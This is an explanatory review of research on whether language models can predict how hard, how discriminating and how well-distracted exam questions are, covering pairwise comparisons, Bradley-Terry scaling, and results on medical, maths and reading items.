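Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the uses of computer vision are common knowledge, so people could answer the application question without having followed the lecture. Only attentive viewers would remember the error rate. The answer options probably helped too. Three of the four combinations include the audio clip, so anyone who notices that recognising a voice isn't a visual task can eliminate those three. In the debate, GPT-4o's response mentioned that the audio task might confuse students, but not that it gives the answer away.

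Prompts that had GPT-4o prepare material first helped no more here. The criteria it wrote for itself covered whether a question was clear and reflected the lecture, but not whether strong and weak students would answer it differently. Its example of a good question was an essay question about why the 2012 result mattered.

This pair shows GPT-4o relying on the rule of thumb that a question demanding more thought separates students better, without checking how a student might arrive at the answer. But it is only one pair, which the team chose as an illustration, and the explanation came after the results, so it doesn't show that recall questions usually separate students better.

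A similar rule works better for difficulty. Xu and colleagues divided the quiz questions into those whose answers appear directly in the video and those that require understanding. Viewers who did not see the red rectangles got 56.9% right on the questions that require understanding, compared with 63.0% on the whole quiz. In the database course, instructors had labelled each question easy, medium or hard. Abdelrahman and colleagues report that students got most of the easy and medium questions right but only about half of the hard ones. A careful reader can therefore see some of what makes a question difficult, and a judge that picked up even these broad distinctions would do better than guessing.

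### Weak and unstable, but not uninformed

With plain prompting on EduAgent difficulty, GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 26% of pairs. On the remaining 74% it gave the same answer in both orders, and its CA of 50.80% means that it was right on 50.80 / 74.2, or about 68%, of those. The same calculation for all seven sets of pairs gives these counts:

| Plain prompting | Pairs | Right twice | Contradictory | Wrong twice | Stable answers that were right |
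|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EduAgent, topic coverage | 217 | 207 | 5 | 5 | 98% |
| EduAgent, difficulty | 124 | 63 | 32 | 29 | 68% |
| EduAgent, discrimination | 61 | 30 | 17 | 14 | 68% |
| EduAgent, distractors | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 79% |
| Database course, topic coverage | 286 | 197 | 31 | 58 | 77% |
| Database course, difficulty | 162 | 80 | 58 | 24 | 77% |
| Database course, discrimination | 93 | 46 | 27 | 20 | 70% |

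In every row, GPT-4o was right both times more often than it was wrong both times. A judge with no information should be right both times about as often as it is wrong both times, however often its two answers disagree.

The topic coverage rows also help to explain the contradictions. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers on only 5 of the 217 EduAgent pairs for topic coverage, compared with 32 of 124 for difficulty, so it can compare two questions consistently when their text determines the answer. Order seems to have mattered mostly when the model had little other basis for choosing. Some of the contradictions may not come from order, because the team used GPT-4o's default settings, under which it can answer the same prompt differently each time.

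When asked for reasons on EduAgent difficulty, GPT-4o gave a stable answer on only 51 of the 124 pairs, but 40 of those answers (78%) were right. With plain prompting, it gave 92 stable answers, and a smaller share of them were right, probably because the 51 pairs were the more obvious ones. Even so, for someone who used only stable answers, the two prompts would be closer in quality than their CA scores suggest (32% with reasons and 51% without).

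There are few pairs, particularly for discrimination. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for plain prompting's AA would be about 53% to 73% on the 61 EduAgent pairs and 56% to 72% on the 93 database pairs. For EduAgent difficulty, the interval would be 57% to 71%.

But the pairs share questions. The 124 difficulty pairs draw on only 58 questions, so each question appears in about four pairs on average, and one question with surprising results can make several verdicts wrong together. The real intervals are therefore wider. If the 61 discrimination pairs carried only as much information as half that many independent pairs, the interval would run from 49% to 77%, which just includes the 50% expected from guessing. On the same assumption, the interval for the 93 database pairs would be 53% to 75%. The evidence that GPT-4o can detect discrimination at all is modest, and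 most of it comes from the database course.

A much cruder method shows why a second dataset is valuable. The team compared each question with its learning material using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They first checked on EduAgent whether choosing the more similar or the less similar question gave better results. For discrimination, choosing the more similar question was right on 65.6% of pairs, equal to the best of the six GPT-4o prompts. The same rule was right on only 30.1% of the database pairs. GPT-4o's prompts scored between 61% and 65% there, so its small advantage over chance carried over to new material.

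In a test closer to ranking a whole quiz, the team also had GPT-4o compare the distractors in all 308 EduAgent pairs, including pairs with equal numbers of effective distractors. They scored each question by how often GPT-4o chose it. With plain prompting, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the real number of effective distractors. That is much less impressive than the 73% accuracy on pairs that differ by at least two distractors, although both results come from the same prompt and quizzes.

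### Three annotators on the same task

Nguyen and colleagues also asked three volunteers to do what GPT-4o had done. All were computer science students with some teaching experience. They read the relevant part of the lecture, compared 60 pairs of EduAgent questions and chose the one that better met the requirement. The majority choice counted as the human answer. This is how it compared with the viewers' results, with half a point for GPT-4o whenever it contradicted itself:

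| Requirement | Pairs | Annotators right | GPT-4o right (plain choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 21 | 19 (90.48%) | 15.5 (73.81%) |
| Discrimination | 15 | 8 (53.33%) | 8.5 (56.67%) |
| Distractors | 24 | 21 (87.50%) | 18.5 (77.08%) |

(The annotators' row totals add up to 48 of 60, or 80%. The paper gives 78.33% overall, which is 47 of 60, so one of the figures must be slightly off.)

The annotators predicted difficulty and distractors well, and clearly better than GPT-4o on these pairs, which shows that the questions contain more usable information about student results than GPT-4o extracted. However, the pairs had large gaps, and the annotators studied subjects close to that of the lectures.

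They did no better than guessing on discrimination. They told the team that it was hard to say which question would separate strong from weak students without knowing the students. But with 15 pairs, a score of 8 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 27% and 79%, so this result doesn't show that people can't judge discrimination, or that GPT-4o, which scored half a point more, is better at it.

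### Agreement with annotators in the same study

The annotators also compared 60 pairs of questions written by GPT-4o, and the team used their majority choices as the correct answers. Plain prompting matched these choices on 70.83% of the pairs. It also matched the viewers' results on 70.83% of the 60 human-written pairs, so the study doesn't show a judge that agrees well with people but poorly with student results.

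The two figures are identical, but they come from different pairs. No students answered the machine-written questions, so nobody knows how often the annotators were right about them. All three annotators made the same choice on 75 of the 120 pairs and split two to one on the other 45, so any two of them agreed on 75% of pairs on average. GPT-4o agreed with their majority on 71%, which is not much lower.

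The 60 human-written pairs would allow a proper comparison, since GPT-4o, the annotators and the viewers all dealt with the same questions. The paper reports how accurate GPT-4o and the annotators were on these pairs but not how often they agreed, though the accuracy figures limit the possible range. On the 21 difficulty pairs, the annotators were wrong on 2, and GPT-4o, which judged each pair in both orders, was wrong in 11 of its 42 verdicts. If GPT-4o was wrong in both orders on the 2 pairs that the annotators missed, it agreed with them in 83% of its verdicts. If it was right in both orders on those pairs, it agreed with them in 64%. For discrimination, the same reasoning allows any agreement from 10% to 97%.

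### What newer models might change

All six prompts used OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much stronger models have appeared since. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what the best judges can do now, though its design is still useful.

Newer studies use different test items, so they can't directly show how much model judges have improved. In the medical comparisons by Xiong and colleagues, which include open-weight models from 2026, the models still make many errors in judging difficulty. In their companion study, the commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, rated test items one at a time, and only open-weight models took the scored pairwise test. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues found in *Take Out Your Calculators* that open models were poor direct judges of how hard maths questions are for school pupils. Chen and colleagues tried 168 configurations for predicting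 discrimination on reading questions, and direct predictions did not consistently match real test-takers' results.

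## Difficulty: how well comparisons match real results

Test developers usually need to rank dozens or hundreds of new items by difficulty, so several research teams have combined a model's pairwise comparisons into one ranking and checked it against students' results. On medical licensing items, the ranking from the best open-weight model had a correlation of just over 0.4 with real difficulty. On simple addition and subtraction, the correlation was above 0.8.

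### From verdicts to a scale

The usual way to combine verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a score s and assumes that the judge's choice between items i and j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i judged harder than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

This is the Rasch formula with a second item in place of the student. A computer then finds the scores that make the judge's verdicts most probable. At those scores, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, where a win means the judge called the item harder.

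Xiong and colleagues count a contradictory answer as half a win for each item. Suppose that a judge finds A harder than B in both orders, and B harder than C in both orders, but contradicts itself on A and C. A then has 1.5 wins, B has 1 and C has 0.5. By symmetry, B's score is zero, and A and C are equally far above and below it. If A's score is x, its predicted wins against B and C must add up to 1.5:

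1 / (1 + e^−x) + 1 / (1 + e^−2x) = 1.5

The solution is x = 0.76, so the scores are 0.76, 0 and −0.76. Because A beat B and B beat C, the model now gives A an 82% chance of beating C, although their only direct comparison was a tie.

If the judge had chosen A over C both times, A would have won every comparison and C would have won none. Moving their scores further apart would then always improve the fit slightly, so no finite scores would fit best. Xiong and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on scores far from zero. If the verdicts are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), each item has one win and all three scores are zero.

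Counting wins is easier than fitting a Bradley-Terry model, and it works almost as well when every item is compared with every other. The Bradley-Terry model is more useful when items are compared with different sets of items, because it accounts for how hard those items were. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Liusie and colleagues, who found small but consistent gains from Bradley-Terry when a judge had compared only some of the pairs.

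Brocai and Becker point out that the model predicts the judge will waver between two items with nearly equal scores, so contradictions on such pairs tend to average out. But wrong verdicts on items with very different scores are real errors, and they tend to push an item's score in one direction, which compresses the range of scores and makes the ranking worse.

Some researchers use a model's probabilities instead of its verdicts. If the model gives "A is harder" a probability of 0.8, A receives 0.8 of a win and B receives 0.2. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes this variant and first balances the probabilities from the two presentation orders, so that a bias towards one position does not distort the scale.

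### Converting accuracy into correlation

Some studies report how many pairs a judge gets right, and others report how well its scale correlates with real difficulty. If judge scores and difficulties both follow a normal distribution, a short formula converts one measure into the other.

Take two items at random. Let J be the difference between their scores on the judge's scale and O the difference between their real difficulties, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If scores and difficulties correlate at r, so do these differences, and O consists of a part that follows J and an independent remainder E:

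O = rJ + √(1 − r²) × E

Now treat J and E as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. Because they are independent and equally spread out, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. J is positive on one half of the sheet. O is positive on another half, which is the first one turned by an angle of arccos(r). The scale has the pair in the right order if J and O have the same sign, so the point must lie either where these two halves overlap or in the wedge directly opposite. Each wedge has an angle of π − arccos(r), and the full circle is 2π:

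accuracy = 2 × (π − arccos(r)) / 2π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation (r) | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 58.0% |
| 0.44 | 64.5% |
| 0.60 | 70.5% |
| 0.73 | 76.0% |
| 0.85 | 82.3% |
| 0.95 | 89.9% |

An accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, corresponds to a moderate correlation. Even a correlation of 0.85 leaves more than one pair in six in the wrong order.

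Xiong and colleagues report both correlation and accuracy, so their results can be used to check the formula. For their best judge, it converts correlations of 0.424 and 0.439 into accuracies of 63.9% and 64.5%, exactly what they measured. For their five other judges, it is off by at most about two percentage points. The exact match is partly luck, because the formula describes the order of items on the finished scale, while the measured accuracy comes from individual verdicts. The formula also assumes ordinary correlations, which for normal data are slightly higher than the rank correlations these studies report.

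The conversion works only for pairs drawn at random. It does not apply to GPT-4o's 62% to 69% accuracy in comparing the difficulty of quiz questions, because Nguyen and colleagues had removed the pairs that were close in difficulty.

### Results from 2024

In 2024 the organisation behind the USMLE released 667 retired items and invited researchers to predict their difficulty. Seventeen teams submitted 43 sets of predictions. According to Xiong and colleagues, the winning system's rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.25, and its typical error was 0.299, compared with 0.311 for always predicting the average difficulty. A shortage of items does not seem to have been the main problem, since a predictor that Ha and colleagues trained on 12,038 USMLE items in 2019 reached a correlation of only 0.32.

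Pairwise judging did better on reading tests. *Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension* (2024) used 658 questions from Cambridge English exams, from intermediate to near-native level. Raina and Gales had ChatGPT-3.5 compare each question with 250 others chosen at random and counted its wins. The rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.404. A separate model trained on about 100,000 other reading questions, labelled by school level, reached 0.387. Averaging the two rankings gave 0.437.

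ChatGPT-3.5 tended to pick the question it read first, but Google's Gemini-Pro showed the opposite tendency in Smart's (2024) doctoral thesis, *The Use of Large Language Models to Predict Item Properties*. Smart tested Gemini-Pro on maths and science items from the NAEP, a national survey of American pupils, and found that it was about 10 percentage points more likely to be right when the harder item came second.

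Smart tried dozens of prompts, combined the best ones and repeated the process over several rounds, which raised accuracy from about 55% to 62%. On 258 items not used in this search, the model's difficulty scale correlated at 0.389 with pupils' results. The conversion formula predicts a correlation of 0.37 for an accuracy of 62%, which is close to the measured value.

### Two medical licensing exams

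Xiong and colleagues reused the 667 USMLE items and added 528 from the PANCE. The difficulty values for the PANCE items had never been public, which matters because the USMLE items could have been in a model's training data. They used six open-weight models as judges.

Each item was compared with about 40 others rather than with every other item, which would have required 222,111 pairs for the USMLE alone. The procedure repeatedly paired an item with whichever eligible item had the fewest comparisons so far. This produced 13,520 pairs for the USMLE and 10,680 for the PANCE, or about 6% and 8% of all possible pairs.

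The next table shows each judge's average accuracy and the rank correlation between its Bradley-Terry scores and real difficulty. It also includes correlations for a simpler task, in which the same models rated one item at a time from 0 to 100. The correlations cover 466 USMLE items and 370 PANCE items, which Xiong and colleagues call the training set. They kept the remaining 201 USMLE items and 158 PANCE items for a final test.

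| Judge | USMLE accuracy | USMLE comparisons | USMLE ratings | PANCE accuracy | PANCE comparisons | PANCE ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.9% | 0.424 | 0.349 | 64.5% | 0.439 | 0.411 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 61.7% | 0.396 | 0.263 | 61.4% | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.9% | 0.342 | 0.288 | 60.8% | 0.318 | 0.226 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 57.3% | 0.294 | 0.239 | 58.1% | 0.246 | 0.176 |
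| MedGemma 27B | 57.7% | 0.232 | 0.134 | 56.2% | 0.158 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.0% | 0.174 | 0.077 | 53.1% | 0.062 | 0.154 |

Larger models did not always perform better. Gemma 4 beat two models with about four times as many parameters. It also did far better than Gemma 3, which is nearly the same size. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 adapted to medicine, judged pairs slightly better than the original.

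Gemma 4's accuracy rose above 80% only for the pairs with the largest gaps in real difficulty. The assumptions behind the conversion formula show why this is to be expected. For two items whose difficulties are d standard deviations apart, the chance that the judge's scale has them in the right order is

Φ( r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.44, a gap of one standard deviation gives 64% and a gap of two gives 76%. Reaching 80% takes a gap of about 2.4, and only about one random pair in twelve is that far apart. A test maker could therefore use such a judge to notice that an item is probably much harder than another, but not to fine-tune the order of similar items.

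Xiong and colleagues also deleted comparisons at random to see how many a scale needs. Gemma 4's correlation on the USMLE was 0.384 with 5 comparisons per item, 0.412 with 10, 0.419 with 15 and 0.424 with 40. Most of the judges came within about 5% of their final correlation after 10 to 15 comparisons per item.

More comparisons did little to improve a weak judge's results. Increasing the comparisons per item from 5 to 40 raised Gemma 3's correlation from 0.158 to 0.174 on the USMLE but left it at about 0.06 on the PANCE. Each verdict depends on how the model generally rates the two items and on some randomness, and extra comparisons cancel out only the randomness. Smart had found a similarly small gain with Gemini-Pro, whose correlation rose from 0.389 to 0.41 with about eight times as many comparisons. Adding verdicts from GPT-3.5 did not help. It was a worse judge than Gemini-Pro, and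 Smart suggests that the two models may have shared many of their errors.

Research on human judges has arrived at a similar number of comparisons, but using reliability as the standard. Xiong and colleagues cite Verhavert and colleagues' analysis of 49 studies, in which 10 to 14 comparisons per object gave a reliability of about 0.70. A reliable ranking can still be wrong about difficulty, as with the road haulage experts.

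### The final test, with and without simulated examinees

For the final test, Xiong and colleagues trained statistical models to predict difficulty from several kinds of information. The baseline used only simple features, such as the length of the item, the number of options and whether there was a picture. To this they added Gemma 4's comparisons, its ratings, or signals from simulated examinees. For the last of these, 13 open-weight models answered the items themselves, and the researchers recorded whether each model was right and how its probabilities were spread over the options. These are the rank correlations on the items they had held back:

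| Information used | USMLE (201 items) | PANCE (158 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features | 0.228 | 0.100 |
| Features and ratings | 0.357 | 0.424 |
| Features and simulated examinees | 0.379 | 0.403 |
| Features and comparisons | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| Features, comparisons and simulated examinees | 0.447 | 0.480 |
| All of the above | 0.436 | 0.494 |
| Claude Opus 5, one rating per item | 0.443 | 0.488 |

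Comparisons were the most useful single addition on both exams. Adding simulated examinees to them raised the correlation by 0.022 on the USMLE and 0.030 on the PANCE, but both confidence intervals include zero, so the improvement could be due to chance. The correlations themselves also have wide intervals, such as 0.33 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.447 on the USMLE.

The USMLE result is clearly better than the 0.25 from the 2024 competition, which used the same 201 test items. The reduction in error is modest, however. Always predicting the average gives a typical error of 0.311, and the combination with the highest rank correlation gives 0.280, about a tenth lower. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the predictions cannot replace pretesting. They suggest using them to flag items that may be unusually easy or hard, or as extra information when only a few examinees have answered an item.

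Claude Opus 5, in the last row of the table, rated each item once, with no training on exam results and no comparisons, and did about as well as the best combination of open-weight signals. This may be the most important result for anyone who can use a commercial model. Exam boards may still prefer open-weight models, because they can run them on their own computers without sending secret items to another company.

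### Six areas of primary-school mathematics

Kolesnikova and colleagues obtained much higher correlations with items from MathGarden, an online practice system for Dutch primary schools. They used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The items came from six areas of mathematics, and pupils answered them between September 2017 and July 2018. The pupils in each area were from a single grade, and the average number of answers per item ranged from about 900 to 4,100 across the areas.

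MathGarden gives harder items to stronger pupils, so the raw proportion correct would make hard items look too easy. The team therefore fitted a Rasch model in each area and used it to estimate the proportion of the whole grade that would answer each item correctly. They then sorted the items by difficulty, divided them into four equal groups and drew 15 from each, giving 60 items per area.

The models compared all 1,770 possible pairs in each area. The prompt named the grade, the type of task and the time limit but omitted the correct answers. The model had to reply with a single digit and no explanation. Each pair appeared in only one order, chosen at random, so the experiment does not show how often a model would have contradicted itself if the order were reversed. But a bias towards one position should largely average out over the 59 comparisons per item.

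The next table gives rank correlations with real difficulty, averaged over the three models. It includes two versions of a rating task, in which the models estimated what proportion of pupils would solve each item.

| Area | Plain comparisons | Plain ratings | Ratings with probabilities and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.845 | 0.582 | 0.840 |
| Addition | 0.835 | 0.426 | 0.740 |
| Division | 0.764 | 0.625 | 0.738 |
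| Multiplication | 0.678 | 0.482 | 0.580 |
| Order of operations | 0.641 | 0.551 | 0.632 |
| Word problems | 0.617 | 0.252 | 0.503 |
| Mean | 0.730 | 0.486 | 0.672 |

The mean of 0.730 for plain comparisons has a 95% confidence interval of 0.686 to 0.767. By the conversion formula, the scale would order about 76% of random question pairs correctly overall, from 71% for word problems to 82% for subtraction.

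Word problems came last in all three columns. They were in Dutch, while the instructions were in English, so Kolesnikova and colleagues could not tell whether the models had trouble with the language or with the more complicated structure of the tasks.

### Why arithmetic was easier to judge

Better models probably don't explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.44. GPT-4o dates from 2024, yet its average on the arithmetic tasks was slightly better than those of the other two models. Gemma 4, which did best on the medical items, is much newer.

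The subject being tested probably matters a great deal. "0 + 18" is clearly easier for a six-year-old than a sum with two-digit numbers and carrying. Medical items offer fewer such clues, partly because their writers follow guidelines that forbid padding, misleading details and overly complicated wording. Kolesnikova and colleagues always compared sums of the same type, while a medical pair may consist of a heart problem and a skin disease. The judge then has to estimate which of two unrelated topics candidates know better.

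Smart's results offer a partial check on whether difficulty is easier to see in mathematics, because the same model and prompt covered several subjects and ages. The correlation was higher for mathematics than for science in 12th grade (0.66 and 0.26) but lower in 4th grade (0.34 and 0.46). The groups are also small. With only 39 items in 12th-grade mathematics, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.81.

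The answer format may also have helped, because Kolesnikova and colleagues chose only items for which children write their own answer. In a multiple-choice exam, the plausibility of the wrong options can make a hard item easy or an easy one hard, so the judge has to predict their effect as well.

A wider range of difficulty raises correlations, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the two teams' results than it first appears. Drawing equal numbers of items from four difficulty groups ensures a mix of easy and hard items, but it does not make the sample more varied than the collection it came from. That collection had mostly easy tasks and a fairly narrow range, which should have lowered the correlations. The PANCE items varied widely in difficulty, so a lack of variety does not explain the judges' weaker results there. But the two teams report difficulty on different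 scales, so range could still account for some of the gap.

Neither team gave the same judges both sets of items, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from the items and how much from the models and prompts.

### Comparing items or rating them one by one

In both studies, comparisons usually predicted difficulty better than ratings did. Among the medical judges, comparisons did better in 11 of 12 cases, and the exception was Gemma 3 on the PANCE. In the mathematics study, plain comparisons averaged 0.730 and plain ratings averaged 0.486.

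One reason is that a model can compare two tasks without placing them on a scale of difficulty. It can judge which is harder mostly by understanding the tasks, whereas predicting that 60% of pupils will solve a task requires information about how able the pupils are. Other parts of the advantage depend more on how the researchers set up the two methods.

Xiong and colleagues made about 40 requests per item for comparisons, but only one per item for ratings. Each item appeared in 40 comparisons, and each comparison was run in both orders but covered two items. Their results with only 5 requests per item allow a fairer test. Gemma 4's comparisons then reached 0.384 on the USMLE, still above the 0.349 for its ratings, and 0.402 on the PANCE, slightly below the 0.411 for its ratings.

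The two prompts also assigned the model different roles. It acted as an examinee when comparing questions and as an experienced item writer and testing specialist when rating them. Some of the difference could come from the role.

Raina and Gales tested both methods with the same number of requests. For each reading question, they averaged 250 ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 and, separately, used 250 comparisons. Ratings reached 0.183 and comparisons 0.404, so more requests alone can't explain the advantage of comparisons, at least for that older model. But repeating a rating mostly smooths out randomness, while each new comparison adds information about another question.

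The scale for ratings can also be too coarse. Kolesnikova and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 with one decimal place, which leaves only 11 possible values for 60 items, so many items had to tie. To get finer estimates, they averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives 0.7 a probability of 60% and 0.8 a probability of 40%, its estimate becomes 0.74. This change alone raised the average correlation for ratings from 0.486 to 0.625.

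Adding two example items with known difficulty raised it further to 0.672. Neither change had much effect on comparisons, whose averages stayed between 0.708 and 0.732. With both changes, the remaining advantage of comparisons was too small to distinguish from chance for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but it was still distinguishable for Qwen.

In practice, the choice between comparing items and rating them may depend on cost. With GPT-4o, comparing every pair in all six areas cost $5.32, and rating every item cost $0.16. Both amounts are small for a few hundred items, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so a large item bank would need a design that compares only some pairs.

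The medical results also suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the method. Opus 5's single ratings did slightly better on the USMLE test items than the predictions based on Gemma 4's comparisons (0.443 versus 0.425). It is unknown whether Opus 5 would improve if it compared items.

### Predictors trained on students' results

The highest correlations in this field come from systems that learn from items students have already answered. In *Estimating Item Difficulty Using Large Language Models and Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, Razavi and Powers (2025) used a language model to describe features of test items for American children from kindergarten to fifth grade, then trained other programs to predict difficulty from those features. The predictions correlated at up to 0.87 with the difficulties measured in field tests.

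That result does not show that a language model can judge which items children find hard. Training can exploit any regular relationship between an item's features and its difficulty, even a reversed one. Suppose a model consistently called the easier of two items the harder one. A program trained to predict difficulty from the model's answers would learn to reverse them and do very well, but someone who asked the model directly would get the wrong item almost every time, because nothing would correct its answers.

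Training also requires student data, which a judge is supposed to make unnecessary. An exam board with thousands of pretested items can train a predictor for its next batch, but a teacher writing a first test cannot. The predictor may also do worse on new items that are unlike the old ones. Kolesnikova and colleagues cite BERT-IRT, a 2024 system by Yancey and colleagues, whose correlations were 0.88 to 0.89 for new items similar to its training data and 0.76 for items built around new words.

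Xiong and colleagues made their final predictions with statistical models trained on the difficulties of 466 USMLE and 370 PANCE items. Real results also helped to choose Gemma 4 from the six judges but did not affect its Bradley-Terry scores. On the USMLE, those scores alone had a correlation of 0.424 with difficulty on the training items, and the trained model that combined them with simple features had a correlation of 0.425 on the test items. Most of the trained model's predictive power therefore seems to come from the judge.

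Training does not guarantee a good result either, as the 2024 medical competition showed. In *Item Difficulty Modeling Using Fine-Tuned Small and Large Language Models*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found that combining the votes of several small trained models improved their predictions. GPT-4 did poorly on the same task, and asking it to reason step by step did not help substantially.

The 0.87 correlation also depends on mixing grades. Razavi and Powers found much lower correlations within a single grade. The same was true of GPT-4o's direct difficulty ratings, which reached 0.81 to 0.83 across all grades. Recognising that fifth-grade items are harder than kindergarten ones raises a predictor's correlation across grades. Benton described the same effect for exam papers with a few very easy sums.

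A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that differences between grades account for three-quarters of the variation in both the real difficulties and the predictions, and that the predictor gets these differences exactly right. If its correlation within each grade is only 0.4, its overall correlation is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85

Someone choosing items for a single fifth-grade class would get predictions with a correlation of 0.4.

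## Discrimination and distractors: separating stronger from weaker students

Discrimination depends on which students answer an item correctly, not on how many, so two equally hard items can have opposite effects in a test. Suppose that 40 students sit a physics test that includes these two items:

- **Flask item:** "Water in a sealed flask boils at 80 °C. What does this tell you about the pressure in the flask?" The key is that it is below normal atmospheric pressure.
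- **Kettle item:** "At what temperature does water boil?" The key is 100 °C, and one of the distractors is "it depends on the pressure".

The teacher sorts the students by total score into four groups of ten and counts the right answers:

| Group | Flask item | Kettle item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 (strongest) | 9 | 3 |
| All 40 students | 24 | 24 |

Both items have a proportion correct of 0.60, but success correlates with the group number at 0.46 on the flask item and −0.46 on the kettle item. The stronger students have learned that the boiling point changes with pressure, so many of them choose an option the teacher marked as wrong. Even with a perfect prediction of difficulty, the teacher would have no reason to drop the kettle item.

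The two-parameter model extends the Rasch model by giving each item its own discrimination value, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

In a class where half the students are one unit above an item's difficulty and half are one unit below, 62% of the stronger half and 38% of the weaker half answer correctly if the item's discrimination, a, is 0.5. If a is 2, the figures are 88% and 12%, but half the class still gets the item right.

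*Response-free item difficulty modelling for multiple-choice items with fine-tuned transformers* (2026) gives two reasons why discrimination may be especially hard to predict from an item's text. First, a predictor has to capture how success changes with ability, not just the average success rate. Second, student data give less precise estimates of discrimination than of difficulty, so the predictor has to match noisier values. The systematic reviews that the paper examines consider only difficulty.

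### Asking 42 models for a number

Chen and colleagues tested discrimination on 793 multiple-choice reading items from Cambridge English exams. The items belong to 120 tasks at four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (near-native), and each item has a discrimination value measured in pretests with real candidates.

Chen and colleagues showed each model one item at a time, rather than pairs to compare, along with the passage, the correct answer and the exam level. They asked for the item's discrimination as a number between −1 and 1, and the prompt explained what the number means. The team gave 42 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.5, four prompts each. One prompt assigned no role, and the others told the model to act as a weak, average or good student. Comparisons often worked better than ratings for predicting difficulty, so the same models might have predicted discrimination better by comparing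 pairs.

The predictions were close to useless for ranking items at the same level. Across the 168 combinations of model and prompt, the median rank correlation with real discrimination was 0.012, and the middle half of the correlations lay between −0.015 and 0.044. The best combination, GPT-5.5 playing a weak student, reached 0.172. By the conversion formula for difficulty scales, that would put about 55% of random same-level pairs in the right order.

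Chen and colleagues point out that picking the best of 168 results after the fact overstates performance. If no combination had any real signal, sampling error alone would typically produce a best result of about 0.09. GPT-5.5 did clearly better than that, and it also reached 0.103 without a role, so it probably detected some signal, though very little.

Noise in the candidates' results is unlikely to explain such low correlations. If 200 candidates had answered each item, for example, someone who knew every item's true discrimination would still reach a correlation of about 0.86 within a level.

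### Ranking items within one level

Average discrimination in the Cambridge data falls from 0.414 at B1 to 0.336 at B2, 0.304 at C1 and 0.239 at C2. Chen and colleagues found that predicting each item's discrimination from the average for its level, without reading the item, produced a correlation of 0.266 across the whole collection, compared with 0.152 for the best direct prediction. But this method gives all B2 items the same value, so it can't help someone choose among items for a B2 exam.

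The team therefore ranked the items separately at each level and averaged the four correlations, giving more weight to levels with more items. With GPT-5.5 in the role of a weak student, the correlations were 0.162, 0.145, 0.189 and 0.330. The highest, 0.330, came from only 62 items.

Differences between exam levels often lowered the correlations for discrimination here, whereas differences between school grades had raised those for difficulty in Razavi and Powers's study. GPT-4.1's predictions had a correlation of −0.140 across all items but 0.053 within levels. When the team removed the level from the prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.005. GPT-4.1 had apparently assumed that items on more advanced exams discriminated better, when they actually discriminated worse.

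Passage length and difficulty seem to have skewed other models' predictions in a similar way. In 19 models with negative overall correlations, predicted discrimination rose with passage length (average correlation 0.340) and with the item's real difficulty (0.180), but real discrimination fell as difficulty rose (correlation −0.374).

Guessing may be one reason the harder items discriminated less. Suppose candidates who don't know the answer choose at random among four options. If 85% get an item right, 80% knew the answer and 5% guessed it. If only 40% get an item right, 20% knew the answer and 20% guessed it, so half of the right answers don't reflect ability.

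Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models only lacked information about typical values. They gave three models four example items from the same level, with their real discrimination values. This improved the overall correlation in all nine runs. GPT-4.1's average correlation rose from −0.140 to 0.176, and its typical error fell from 0.193 to 0.144, which is still larger than the 0.133 that comes from predicting the overall average every time. But its correlation within levels fell from 0.053 to −0.012, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.103 to 0.038. The examples kept predictions in a sensible range, with at least 98% between 0.2 and 0.6, but didn't help the models identify which items discriminate better.

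### An estimate from the models' own answers

Chen and colleagues got better results with a different method. They had the models answer the items without the answer key and treated each of the 168 sets of answers as one test-taker's. For each item, they then correlated success on that item with the score on the other items at the same level, much as a test maker would with real candidates.

The next table compares this estimate with three other methods. All the correlations are within levels.

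| Method | Data from real candidates | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 168 direct predictions | None | 0.172 | 0.109 to 0.242 |
| Estimate from the models' answers | None | 0.231 | 0.168 to 0.300 |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on item texts | Discrimination of other items | 0.014 | −0.067 to 0.091 |
| Prediction from real difficulty | Difficulty of the same item, discrimination of others | 0.246 | 0.173 to 0.314 |

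The last row is a useful benchmark. It predicts discrimination from each item's difficulty for real candidates alone, because harder items in this collection tend to discriminate less. The answers of 42 models were about as informative as this difficulty measure. However, a test maker can't use the benchmark for new items, because their difficulty is unknown until candidates have answered them.

The estimate of 0.231 does not mean that the models behaved like weak and strong students. Telling a model to act as a good student instead of a weak one raised its accuracy by only 0.56 percentage points on average. The average correlation was −0.006 when the team used only the four sets of answers from a single model, and 0.210 when it used one set from each of the 42 models with no roles.

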